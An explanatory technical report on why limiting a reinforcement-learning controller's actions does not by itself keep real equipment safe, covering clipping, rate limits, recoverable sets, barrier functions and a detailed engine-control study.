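# Action limits in reinforcement learning on real equipment, and why they do not make the whole system safe

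## Training a controller on real equipment and limiting its actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Most of the method's early successes came in games and simulators, where a bad trial does no damage. Engineers have since applied it to physical machines, including combustion engines, robots and the cooling plants of large buildings, where a bad trial can break something. A common protection is to restrict the commands that the controller may send. Such a restriction is easy to program and check, but how much it improves safety depends on the machine.

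### The learning loop

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres of water in a room at 20 °C, and its owner wants to keep the water at 60 °C using an electric heater inside the tank. The learning controller is the *agent*. The tank, the heater, the thermometer and any controllers already built into them make up the *plant*. Once a minute the agent reads the *state*, here the water temperature, and sends an *action*, here the heater power for the next minute. It then receives a *reward*, for instance minus the number of degrees between the reading and 60 °C, so a reading of 57 °C gives a reward of −3. The *policy* is the rule that sets the heater power for each reading, and the agent learns by adjusting it to increase the total reward over time.

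Suppose the tank loses 50 watts for every degree by which the water is warmer than the room. With the power *P* in kilowatts and the temperature *T* in degrees, one minute changes the water as follows:

T(next) = T + 0.143 × (P − 0.05 × (T − 20))

The factor 0.143 is how many degrees one kilowatt warms 100 litres in a minute. Holding the temperature at 60 °C takes 2 kW. An engineer who trusted this formula would have little need for a learning controller. The agent starts without the formula and learns only from its readings and rewards.

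The usual theory assumes the *Markov property*, which means that once the present state and the action are known, a record of earlier states would not improve the forecast of the next step. In the formula above, the water temperature has this property. It would not if the heater had a heavy metal body, because the metal stays hot after the power drops. Two tanks at 60 °C, one with a hot element and one with a cold one, would then respond differently to the same command. People who work with real plants often assume the property even though they know it holds only roughly. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) gave their agent 50 features drawn from the plant's sensors and called them the state, but noted in a footnote that the system need not be Markovian with respect to them.

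### Why exploration is a hazard

An agent that always sends the power it currently rates best cannot learn whether another power level would work better. Most algorithms for continuous commands therefore add random noise to the policy's output, which engineers call *exploration*. The noise is usually drawn afresh at each step from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If its standard deviation is 0.5 kW and the policy outputs 2 kW, the heater receives between 1.5 and 2.5 kW about two-thirds of the time. Engineers typically reduce the noise as training goes on.

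Exploration noise can itself damage hardware. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) trained an agent to control a robot's flexible neck, which four tendons pull into position. The agent adjusted the tendon forces thirty times a second. They first used independent noise at each step, but had to stop early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons, which rub on their bearings, and would have broken them. Their set-up kept each tendon force between 10 and 40 newtons and limited each change to 5 newtons, though they do not say explicitly that both limits were active in the abandoned run. Even with both limits, the force on a tendon could go from one end of its permitted range to the other in six steps, or a fifth of a second. Training succeeded once they used smoother noise.

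Smoother noise puts less strain on the actuators but moves the machine further. In *Fade to...Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm by noise alone, for 50 steps at a time. They varied how strongly each draw resembled the ones before it, but kept the distribution of the noise at each step the same. The gripper strayed an average of 24.5 cm from its starting point with independent draws and 61.4 cm with the most strongly correlated noise, which also reduced the jerkiness of the commands by a factor of 19. The tank behaves in the same way. Over 100 minutes, independent noise of 0.5 kW typically shifts the water temperature by about half a degree, because the highs and lows mostly cancel, whereas an error of 0.5 kW that keeps the same sign throughout shifts it by about five degrees.

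### Why anyone trains on the plant itself

Many plants have no simulator good enough to train a policy before installing it. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes data-centre cooling as too complex to model properly and robotic assembly of arbitrary objects as too varied to model case by case. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained on a test engine because existing models of its combustion were not accurate enough, even though a single unsuitable command could severely damage the engine.

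Old operating records do not provide enough information either. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from the rule-based controller that their agent was to replace. That controller did the same thing in the same circumstances, so many of the actions never varied, and a model trained on the records often predicted from the state alone, without using the actions. More varied data had to come from trying different settings on the real chillers, which produced one data point every five minutes.

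Plants also change over time. In the same cooling systems, mineral scale, biofilm and dirt build up on the heat exchangers over months and years, and cleaning then removes them abruptly. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, add manufacturing tolerances, which make two copies of one product behave differently. A policy tuned to a plant as it was last year, or to another copy of the same product, may therefore be wrong for the plant it now controls. Garg et al. had an agent tune the heat pump of an electric car on a vehicle test bench and cut the calibration time by 69% compared with the conventional method.

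The trials take place on real equipment, which Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) describe in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* as almost always slow, fragile or expensive to run. The learning method itself does not protect this equipment. In a survey table in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from something engineers add.

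### Where the limiter sits

Engineers usually add a limiter, which is software between the agent and the actuator that receives the agent's proposed action and passes on a permitted command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) describes one such design as an add-on module between the agent and the plant. The limiter has to come after the exploration noise. Suppose the policy proposes 2.9 kW, the noise adds 0.4 kW and the limit is 3 kW. A limiter placed after the noise sends 3 kW to the actuator, but if it checks the policy's output before the noise is added, the actuator receives 3.3 kW.

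Running the limiter on hardware that does not depend on the agent also helps. Bedei and colleagues ran the policy and its noise on a small separate computer, and the safety check on the real-time control unit that drives the engine. When the small computer failed to deliver a command in time, the check on the control unit was the last fallback.

A plant may have other limits on actions that the agent's designers did not write. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. The command a chiller receives then depends on both the designers' limits and the building system's checks, so anyone reviewing such an experiment should ask for logs of what the agent sent and what the equipment received.

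### Kinds of action limit

An *action limit* is any rule that restricts which actions reach the equipment. The simplest is *clipping*, which replaces an action outside a fixed range with the nearest value in that range. For example, if the range is 0 to 3 kW, clipping changes 3.3 kW to 3 kW and −0.2 kW to 0 kW.

A *rate limit* caps how much a command may change from one step to the next. If a heater is running at 2 kW and the cap is 0.5 kW per minute, a request for 3 kW raises the power to only 2.5 kW after one minute. During exploration, rate limits protect against wear better than against large movements of the plant, because they reduce the rapid variation that wears tendons and valves but allow the slow, persistent variation that moves the plant furthest.

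A *state-dependent limit* changes with the measured condition of the plant, for instance 3 kW while the water is below 65 °C and 1 kW above that. *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2023) gives the example of an agent that controls a valve feeding exhaust gas back into a vehicle engine's intake. A maximum valve position applies only while the vehicle passes from idling to pulling away, when too much exhaust gas can stall the engine. A second limit, which always applies, prevents the agent from moving the valve by more than 50% of its travel per second.

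Designers often combine these three kinds of limit, which can then conflict. *Learning-Based Decision Making for Combustion Phasing Control in Multi-Fuel CI Engines* (2026) keeps two engine commands within fixed ranges, and gives one of them a rate limit and a ceiling that falls as the fuel's measured cetane number (how readily it ignites) rises. The ceiling never drops faster than the rate limit allows. As an illustration, if the command is at 90 on a scale of 100, the rate limit is 10 per engine cycle, and the maximum for a newly measured fuel is 50, then the ceiling for the next cycle is 80 and the command needs four cycles to come down to 50. During the first three, it obeys every limit in force but exceeds the maximum for that fuel.

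Unlike all of these, a *safety filter* predicts the consequences of each proposed action and replaces the action if the prediction is bad. In work on discrete states, it is usually called a *shield*. For the tank, a filter could put each proposed power into the formula above and reject any that would take the water past a chosen temperature. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain that a guarantee needs a model covering everything safety-relevant that the real system might do, including errors and disturbances, and that the approach does not apply where nobody has such a model. This is a problem for plants whose owners turned to trial and error because they lacked a good model.

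### Two other things called clipping

Papers on reinforcement learning use the word "clipping" for two operations that do not limit the commands sent to equipment. One is part of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm. When PPO updates the policy, it compares how probable each recorded action is under the new policy and under the old one, and clips the ratio of the two to a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2. Moving the ratio further beyond the band does not improve the training objective in that update. This keeps learning steady, but over many small updates the policy can still reach the point of sending 5 kW to the heater.

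The other is reward clipping, which limits the score. Bedei and colleagues used a version of it alongside their limits on the engine's commands. They passed each part of the reward through a function that levels off for large errors, then added a small sloping term so that worse results still scored somewhat worse. The engine never receives the reward, so clipping it does not directly limit the commands. Plain reward clipping can also hide danger from the agent. If the tank's reward cannot fall below a floor of −10, and water at 75 °C already reaches that floor, water at 95 °C earns the same score. Saying that an experiment "used clipping" is therefore not evidence of safety unless the reader knows which quantity the software clipped.

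### Commands and outcomes

Control theorists often write all the requirements on a plant as one inequality, g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the command. This inequality covers two kinds of requirement, one of which can be enforced much more fully than the other.

Software can enforce an action limit by checking each command before sending it and correcting any value that is out of bounds. This requires no model of the physical system. Barring a programming error, every command stays within a fixed range for as long as the program runs. The limit does not guarantee how the equipment responds. For example, a valve that is stuck open stays open whatever command the software sends.

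An *outcome constraint* limits what the plant does, such as the temperature or pressure it reaches. The outcome follows the command, so enforcing the constraint requires a prediction. Suppose the water in a tank is at 60 °C and the agent commands 3 kW of heating. In the next minute, a full tank warms by 0.14 °C, a half-full tank with the same heat loss by 0.29 °C, and a full tank in a room at 30 °C by 0.21 °C. The thermometer reading and the command are the same in all three cases, so they are not enough to predict the temperature rise.

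Luo and colleagues explicitly distinguished constraints on actions from constraints on measured quantities. The agent had to satisfy the plant's 59 constraints on actions without exception. They judged a firm guarantee impossible for the 24 constraints on measured quantities, and designed the agent to satisfy those provided its prediction model was correct. In the heat pump studied by Garg and colleagues, the agent's command affects the constrained quantities only indirectly. The agent sets a single target for how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. Two conventional feedback loops, which disturb each other, then move the expansion valve and the compressor. The safety constraints apply to the pressure and temperature at the compressor's outlet.

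Software can enforce limits on commands exactly, but operators care about outcomes, and a plant can be unsafe even when every command is within its limit. Suppose the water must never exceed 70 °C, and an engineer limits the heater to 3 kW. If the agent sends 3 kW every minute, starting with the water at 60 °C, the water passes 70 °C after about an hour and a half and settles at 80 °C. With a limit of 2.5 kW, the water settles at 70 °C, but if the room warms to 30 °C, it settles at 80 °C again. The limiter works perfectly in each case.

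## What a limit on actions proves

With a 3 kW limit, the water tank stops warming at 80 °C only because it loses more heat as it warms, until the loss equals the heater's full power. On a plant without such a loss, an equally strict limit gives no ceiling. A model with one state and one action shows the difference:

x(k+1) = a · x(k) + u(k), with |u(k)| ≤ U

Here x(k) is the plant's deviation from its desired condition at step k, u(k) is the agent's action, and U is the action limit. The number a describes how the deviation changes without any action. If a is 0.9, the deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step. If a is 1, the deviation stays the same, and if a is 1.1, the deviation grows by a tenth at each step.

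### A plant that settles by itself

If a = 0.9, U = 1 and x lies between −10 and 10, the next deviation is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 in size. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the state never leaves that range. In general the bound is U/(1 − a). If the state starts at zero and the agent sends +1 at every step, the state reaches 6.5 after ten steps and 9.0 after 22, then approaches 10 without passing it. Halving U halves the bound to 5. For the tank, where x is the number of degrees above room temperature, a is about 0.993 and a 3 kW limit gives a bound of 60 degrees, which corresponds to the 80 °C found earlier.

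The calculation does not depend on the policy, so it holds for an untrained agent, exploration noise and even sabotage. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) extends it to plants with many states and several actuators. The paper replaces |x| with a function V that grows with the distance from rest. If V starts at zero, each step multiplies it by a factor below 1, and the limited commands can add only a fixed amount per step, then V never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Every state the commands can reach therefore lies inside an ellipsoid.

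The bound on x protects the plant only if it lies within the outcome constraints. If the plant fails when |x| exceeds 6, an agent with U = 1 can break it at the ninth step. The engineer would have to lower U to 0.6 to prevent this.

### A plant that accumulates, and one that diverges

With a = 1, the plant accumulates its inputs, as a closed tank accumulates the water pumped into it. An agent that sends +1 at every step moves the state by 100 in 100 steps and by 1,000 in 1,000. Halving U halves the speed of the drift, but the total drift is still unbounded for any U above zero. A well-informed controller can stop the drift at any time by sending zero, and can bring the state back from anywhere, though more slowly when U is smaller.

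With a = 1.1, the limit also determines whether the state can return. To hold the state at x, a controller must cancel the growth of 0.1x, which it can do only if 0.1|x| is at most U. With U = 1, it can hold deviations up to U/(a − 1) = 10. Halving U reduces that maximum to 5.

Suppose the state is at 6. With U = 1, full opposite action moves it to 5.6, then 5.16, and the controller can bring it to zero in ten steps. With U = 0.5, the state grows to 6.1, then 6.21, even under full opposite action, and passes 10 at the seventeenth step, so the controller can no longer recover under the tighter limit.

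Stein (2003) made the same argument for plants with many states in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. If such a plant deviates far enough along the direction in which it diverges, a bounded command cannot bring it back. He noted that this holds for limits on rate as well as size. One of his examples was the X-29, a research aircraft whose pitch errors could double in about 0.12 seconds without control. In simulations with rate-limited control surfaces, the aircraft followed small step commands, though with a large overshoot. As the commands grew, the surfaces reached their rate limit, and a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge. Stein also cited press reports that attributed the February 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype to control laws that became unstable when the surfaces reached their rate limits. The investigators had not yet published their final conclusions.

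When actuators are limited, engineers often make the controller gentler so that its commands seldom exceed the limit. Braslavsky and Middleton, in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, consider this useful for plants that are stable without control, but warn of "sensitivity problems" with unstable ones.

### Adding a disturbance

Real plants also receive pushes that nobody commands, such as a change in room temperature. Add a disturbance w(k) of at most W to each step:

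x(k+1) = a · x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ W

The table gives the results for W = 0.2.

| Plant | Quantity | U = 1, W = 0 | U = 0.5, W = 0 | U = 1, W = 0.2 | U = 0.5, W = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | Bound on the deviation under any policy | 10 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| a = 1 | Fastest drift per step, with no bound on the total | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| a = 1.1 | Largest deviation that a controller can always hold | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

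On the plant that settles, the agent and the disturbance may push in the same direction, so the bound becomes (U + W)/(1 − a). Halving U no longer halves the bound, because the action limit does not reduce the disturbance.

On the plant that diverges, a controller must use part of its action limit to cancel the disturbance, which reduces the range of states it can hold to (U − W)/(a − 1). Halving U then cuts this range from 8 to 3, and at U = 0.2 the controller cannot hold any state. On the accumulating plant, U must also be at least W. With U = 0.1, the disturbance can move the state by 0.1 per step even when the controller opposes it with full effort.

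### The recoverable set

Suppose the plant with a = 1.1 and U = 1 has no disturbance and breaks an outcome constraint when |x| exceeds 20. Its *safe set*, the states in which it breaks no outcome constraint, runs from −20 to 20. A plant at 15 is in the safe set, but no permitted actions can keep it there. Even if the controller pushes back toward zero with the largest permitted action at every step, the state moves to 15.5, then 16.05, and passes 20 at the eighth step. An operator who watches only the constraint sees nothing wrong for the first seven steps. Because of states like this, Schoellig and colleagues define safety by sets that the plant can stay in, rather than by its present condition.

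A set of states is *forward invariant* under a policy if the plant, once in the set, stays there while that policy runs. It is *controlled invariant* if every state in it has a permitted action that keeps the plant in the set. The *recoverable set* is the largest controlled invariant set inside the safe set. In the example, it runs from −10 to 10.

Terminology varies between papers. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses "constraint set" for what this report calls the safe set, and "safe set" for a controlled invariant set inside it. A claim that a plant "stays in the safe set" can therefore refer to either set, depending on the paper.

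The definition becomes stricter when there are disturbances. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires each state to have one action that keeps the plant in the set under every disturbance in the permitted range, because the controller has to choose an action before the disturbance is known.

A largest controlled invariant set always exists because the union of two such sets is also controlled invariant (*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, 2023). The same paper shows that a controlled invariant set remains one when the designer permits more actions or the disturbances become smaller, since the actions that kept the plant in the set are still available. Tightening an action limit can therefore only shrink the recoverable set or leave it unchanged.

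The effect also occurs in plants that don't run away by themselves. Wang and colleagues computed the recoverable set for a model car on a race track, with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and acceleration and braking of at most 1 m/s². As the speed rises, the set excludes more positions near the edge of the track, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. At that braking limit, the car needs about 1.1 m to stop from top speed. Halving the limit out of caution would raise the distance to 2.25 m and make some recoverable positions unrecoverable.

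*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that from any state outside the recoverable set, every policy that applies a fixed rule, however it was trained, has a probability below 1 of staying safe for all time. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy were certain to stay safe from a state outside the recoverable set. Consider the collection of all states from which that policy is certain to stay safe. Any state that can follow one of these must also be in the collection, because otherwise the policy would not be certain to stay safe. The collection is therefore controlled invariant, and it lies inside the safe set. Joining it to the recoverable set would give a larger controlled invariant set inside the safe set, but the recoverable set is already the largest such set.

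The result shows that safety cannot be guaranteed from outside the set, but it does not give the probability of failure. That probability could be small on a plant with random disturbances, while failure is inevitable on a plant without randomness, such as the one at 15. The proof relies on the Markov property, so "state" must include everything that affects what happens next.

Two common practices overlook this result. Some experimenters start training episodes from any state that satisfies the constraints. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that there may be no sequence of actions that keeps the plant safe from such a state. In their drone experiments, they redrew the starting state until their software could find a safe course from it. Other designers correct an action only if it would break a constraint at the next step. On the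 plant above, with the state at 9.5, that check accepts an action of +0.5 because the next state, 10.95, is far below 20, even though no permitted action can bring the plant back from there.

Computing the recoverable set is hard for all but small models. Oh and colleagues note that the standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their simulated robot car had at least 40 measurements. When they used a neural network to estimate which states were recoverable, the car still broke some constraints during training, though less often than with the other methods they tested. A second version simulated what would follow each action and accepted the action only if a fallback policy could then bring the car to a stop. With this version, the car broke no constraints in five training runs on each of two tasks.

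### Barrier functions

Designers who cannot compute the whole recoverable set often look for a smaller set that they can prove invariant. A *barrier function* h gives each state a number that is zero or more inside the chosen set and negative outside it. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a simple form of the *barrier condition*, which every action must satisfy:

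h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x(k)), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

If h measures the remaining margin, the condition allows the plant to use at most a fraction γ of it at each step. With γ = 0.1, a margin of 10 is at least 9 after one step and 8.1 after two, and it never becomes negative. The set is therefore forward invariant under any policy whose actions all meet the condition. A small γ lets the plant approach the edge only slowly, while γ = 1 only requires the next state to lie in the set.

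For the tank, the margin h is 70 − T, the number of degrees below 70 °C. With γ = 0.1 and a room at 20 °C, the condition acts as a state-dependent limit, allowing the full 3 kW up to about 69.2 °C, 2.8 kW at 69.5 °C and 2.5 kW at 70 °C. A fixed limit of 2.5 kW gives the same ceiling but heats the water more slowly all the way up. Like the fixed limit, the barrier condition no longer guarantees the ceiling if the room is warmer than the assumed 20 °C. A robust barrier condition must hold for every disturbance in a stated range. If that range includes a room at 30 °C, the permitted power at 70 °C falls to 2 kW.

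A function is a barrier function only if every state in its set has a permitted action that meets the condition. For the plant with a = 1.1 and U = 1, h = 20 − |x| does not qualify, because even the best action at x = 20 leads to x = 21. The function h = 10 − |x| qualifies, but would not if the engineer halved U, because the best action at x = 10 would then lead to x = 10.5.

Checking whether limited actions can keep a system in a chosen set is easy with one state variable. For nonlinear plants with tight action limits, *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging". *Safe Control of Second-Order Systems with Linear Constraints* (2025) proves that, for systems whose actions set accelerations, a bounded range of actions can be enough if the range is large enough. The paper treats how large it must be as a separate problem.

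Even a valid barrier function may exclude much of the plant's usable range, because its set is often smaller than the recoverable set. The discrete-time condition also applies only when the controller acts. Wang and colleagues advise designers to consider what the plant does between actions.

### When an action limit is enough

Controlled invariance requires one good action in each state. An action limit that is to protect the plant from an agent still learning has to achieve more, because the agent may send any action that the limit permits. There must be a set S inside the safe set, containing the starting state, such that

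f(x, u, w) is in S for every x in S, every permitted u and every possible w

where f gives the next state. The agent can then explore as it likes.

A fixed limit can meet this requirement on the plant with a = 0.9. On the plants with a = 1 and a = 1.1, no fixed limit that leaves the agent free to push both ways can meet it, because a steady push eventually drives the state out of any bounded set. A state-dependent limit can meet it on these plants. For a = 1.1, U = 1 and no disturbance, the limiter can require every next state to lie within ±10. For positive x, this means u ≤ 10 − 1.1x, and the original range still applies. The agent keeps its full range up to a deviation of about 8.2. It may send at most 0.1 at a deviation of 9, at most −0.45 at 9.5, and only −1 at 10.

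Engineers can also change the options the agent chooses from. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), the agent flies a simulated quadcopter by selecting the settings of a stabilising feedback controller and never commands the motors directly. Tsai and colleagues ran four policies 40 times each. One policy picked settings at random and switched them 987 times on average in a ten-second flight. None of the flights under any policy broke a constraint.

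The accompanying proof is weaker than that result suggests. It gives a separate invariant set for each group of settings, and a state that is safe under one group may lie outside another group's set. Switching between controllers that are each stable can make a plant unstable, so the proof would need one invariant set that works for every group.

On a real plant, an action limit is enough by itself if all of these conditions hold:

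1. From every state in which the plant may start, every sequence of permitted actions keeps the plant in the safe set, even under the worst disturbance considered.
2. The engineers set the limit for the plant as a whole, since subsystems that each obey their own limits can still push one another into danger.
3. The calculation includes commands still in transit, which will affect the plant whatever the agent sends next.
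4. The limiter knows the state it relies on. A power ceiling that falls with temperature fails if the thermometer reads low.
5. At least one safe action always remains within the limit.

The last condition needs its own check because it can fail when designers combine limits that they checked separately. Suppose the limiter above also has a rate limit of 0.5 per step. At x = 9 the agent sends 0.1, which both limits allow, and the state moves to 10. The limiter must now send −1, but the rate limit allows nothing below −0.4. If it sends −0.4, the state moves to 10.6, from which it cannot return. The designer can avoid this by treating the last command as part of the state and computing the recoverable set for both limits together.

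### What a limit contributes when it is not enough

Few real plants meet all five conditions, but a limit is still useful on the others. It caps the damage from one bad command, since in the model any permitted action changes the next state by at most U compared with no action. It also slows the approach to danger. If the accumulating plant fails beyond 20, an agent without a limit can break it in one step. With U = 1 it needs 21 steps, and with U = 0.5 it needs 41. At one step a minute, an operator or an automatic trip has at least 20 minutes to act.

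On a plant that diverges, a lower action limit may not delay the point at which the state becomes unrecoverable. With a = 1.1 and U = 1, an agent pushing at the limit from zero passes 10, the edge of the recoverable set, at the eighth step. With U = 0.5, the state moves half as fast, but the edge is at 5, so the state still passes it at the eighth step.

The delay becomes useful if the tighter limit applies only to the agent. Suppose the agent's actions are limited to 0.5 and a backup controller's to 1. The agent needs 12 steps to push the plant past 10, and until then the backup can still keep the plant from going any further.

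## Finding the limits by experiment

All the limits calculated so far depend on a known model of the plant. When nobody can model the plant well enough, engineers have to find the limits by trying commands and measuring the results. A command that goes too far can cause the damage the limit is meant to prevent.

### A narrow fixed range

The simplest way to avoid such trials is to let the agent vary one command within a narrow range around a setting that already works. In *Reinforcement learning applied to dilute combustion control for increased fuel efficiency*, Maldonado, Kaul and colleagues (2024) had an agent adjust the fuel quantity in each cycle of a spark-ignition engine. The engine burned a diluted mixture, which saves fuel until combustion starts to vary strongly from one cycle to the next. Bedei and colleagues describe the agent's range of actions in this experiment as narrow.

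Fuel efficiency rose by 1.33% when the mixture ran slightly lean. It rose by 1.09% when a second feedback loop held the mixture at the ratio that the catalytic converter needs, and by 0.30% in a version with a different cost function and half the training time. The agent made these gains within its range, so they do not show how much a wider range would have added.

How much performance an agent loses to a narrow range depends on where the best setting lies, which nobody knows beforehand. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, simulated an electric car's heat pump, where the agent's action is again the refrigerant's cooling target. The known safe setting was 15 degrees. The best setting that kept the required distance from the pressure limit was 23.7 degrees, so an agent confined to within 3 degrees of the start would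 never have found it. On the real car, in one of the conditions they tested, the best setting was 14.4 degrees, which the same narrow range would have included.

A fixed range also has to be safe in the least favourable state. Suppose an engine tolerates fuel injections of up to 0.8 ms after one kind of combustion cycle, but only 0.6 ms after another. The fixed range must then end at 0.6 ms, even if the second kind of cycle is rare.

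### An engine whose limits change with every cycle

Bedei and colleagues faced this problem on a single-cylinder research engine at RWTH Aachen University. The engine used homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI), in which compression ignites the mixture without a spark. This mode is efficient and clean, but when the mixture ignites depends on the temperature and composition of the gas in the cylinder.

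Part of that gas is left over from the previous cycle, because the exhaust valve closes before all the burnt gas has left. The trapped gas helps to heat the fresh charge. A cycle that burned late or incompletely leaves gas of a different temperature and composition, so the next cycle can respond differently to the same fuel injection. The agent sent three commands per cycle: the injection times for gasoline and ethanol, and how long both valves stay closed, which sets the amount of trapped gas.

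The engineers set two outcome constraints. The cylinder pressure could rise by at most 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, because a steeper rise stresses the engine mechanically. The engine's load, measured as a mean pressure over the cycle, could fall at most 0.3 bar below its target, because a larger shortfall suggests a misfire. Nobody knew in advance which combinations of the three commands would meet these constraints.

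Earlier studies of such engines had found that, in stable operation, each cycle affects only the next. Bedei and colleagues therefore sorted the cycles into classes by how the preceding cycle had burned, chiefly by its *combustion phasing*, a measure of when in the crankshaft's rotation the fuel burns, and measured a separate limit for each class. One class covered phasings from 3 to 9 degrees, so all cycles in that class shared one limit even though their trapped gas differed somewhat. It is also less certain that a cycle affects only the next one close to misfire, where operation is no longer stable.

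### Searching outward for the boundary

The search started from a combination of commands known to be safe at the current load. From there it moved in small steps along fixed directions, such as increasing gasoline while keeping the other two commands unchanged. To make distances comparable, Bedei and colleagues rescaled each command so that 0 was the starting point and 1 was the end of its range. The software kept a separate record for every direction in every class, and turned back towards the start when it reached a known limit, the end of the range or a violation.

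Combustion is partly random, so one violation does not locate the boundary. The software therefore averaged the distances at which it updated a limit:

new limit = (z × old limit + R) / (z + 1)

R is the current distance from the start, and z is the number of earlier updates. Suppose the limit is 0.60 after four updates, and the engine then violates a constraint at 0.50. The new limit is (4 × 0.60 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.58, which still allows the setting that just caused the violation. The method can't guarantee safety because it estimates a typical boundary rather than the worst case.

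The measurement run took 68,000 combustion cycles. Bedei and colleagues describe the controller's timing at 1,500 revolutions per minute. At that speed a cycle lasts 80 milliseconds, so the run amounts to about an hour and a half of engine time. The search can find a boundary only by crossing it, so the run exposed the engine to the violations that the limit would later reduce, though the small steps kept each one small. This method works on an engine that survives a slightly excessive pressure rise, but not on equipment that the first violation would destroy.

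### From measured directions to a limit

The agent's proposals rarely lie exactly on a measured direction, so the limiter, which Bedei and colleagues call safety monitoring, has to interpolate. It finds the measured directions closest to the proposal and takes a weighted average of their limits. A direction gets more weight if it is close to the proposal and the search has updated its limit often. The farthest of the chosen directions gets a weight of zero. The table shows an invented example with three directions.

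| Direction | Distance from the proposal | Number of updates | Measured limit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.2 | 40 | 0.45 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.3 | 20 | 0.90 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.50, and the monitor adds a tolerance of 0.15 to get a limit of 0.65. If the agent proposes commands at a distance of 0.80 from the starting point, the monitor moves them straight back towards it until the distance is 0.65, then sends the adjusted commands to the engine.

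Unlike most safety margins, this tolerance loosens the limit. In the example, the final limit of 0.65 lies beyond the measured limits of both directions that count. Bedei and colleagues found the value of 0.15 by trial. They accepted small violations because they had set the limits conservatively and because the violations let the agent learn where the boundary lay.

The interpolation assumes that the boundary of the safe region changes gradually between measured directions, and that every point between the start and the boundary is safe. An unsafe pocket between two measured directions, or one that the search stepped over, would not appear in the records.

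The calculation is simple because the computers have only 13 milliseconds in each cycle to exchange data, run the policy and check its commands. When the monitor replaces an action, the agent also receives a penalty that grows with the distance beyond the limit.

### What happened during training

At first the monitor replaced most of the untrained agent's proposals. For one class of preceding cycle at one load, Bedei and colleagues report that 88.5% of proposals lay outside the limit, including the tolerance, after 2,000 cycles. The share fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000.

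The total reward levelled off after about 50,000 cycles. This took 1.1 hours of engine time, or about two hours including pauses for computation, occasional valve faults and misfires. Measuring the boundary took more cycles than the learning it protected.

Even in the first 1,000 cycles, few pressure rises went far above 5 bar per degree. Bedei and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to random variation and to the tolerance. Cycles with unusually low pressure rises were also more common early on, partly because the tolerance let the agent operate closer to misfire. Both kinds of violation were rarer in the last 1,000 cycles.

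These results suggest that the monitor prevented many steep pressure rises, but there was no training run without it to show how many. The 88.5% figure does not measure this, because a proposal outside an estimated limit would not always have broken a constraint. An unprotected run on the real engine would have been hard to justify, but a simulated engine or a short run with a looser limit could have given a partial comparison.

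In a test after training, the agent exceeded the pressure-rise limit in 19 cycles, by an average of 0.61 bar per degree. A comparison controller exceeded it in 330 cycles, by an average of 1.18 bar per degree. This controller was a neural network trained on the 68,000 measurement cycles to predict the commands that would produce a desired load and combustion phasing. It could not account for the pressure limit, and its target phasing was the same at every load, while the agent delayed combustion at high loads.

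The comparison shows that a controller rewarded for respecting a limit does better than one that ignores it, but the two controllers differed in too many other ways to isolate the monitor's contribution. The comparison controller followed the load target somewhat more closely than the agent, with a typical error of 0.107 bar against 0.137, but the agent used fuel more efficiently.

### The same policy with 19 violations and with 159

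Bedei and colleagues then gave the trained agent a new goal of taking half its fuel energy from ethanol. The existing policy never took more than a quarter. The new goal required combinations of commands that the measurement run had not covered, so the engineers switched the monitor off. They reduced the exploration noise from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.3 and let the policy change slowly.

They tested the policy at the start of this trial, after 60,000 cycles, and after 120,000 cycles. The table shows these results alongside those from the earlier test of the trained agent.

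| Measure | Test after first training | Start of ethanol trial | After 60,000 cycles | After 120,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-rise violations | 19 | 159 | 64 | 4 |
| Mean excess (bar per degree) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Typical load error (bar) | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 30.4% | 30.9% | 32.6% |

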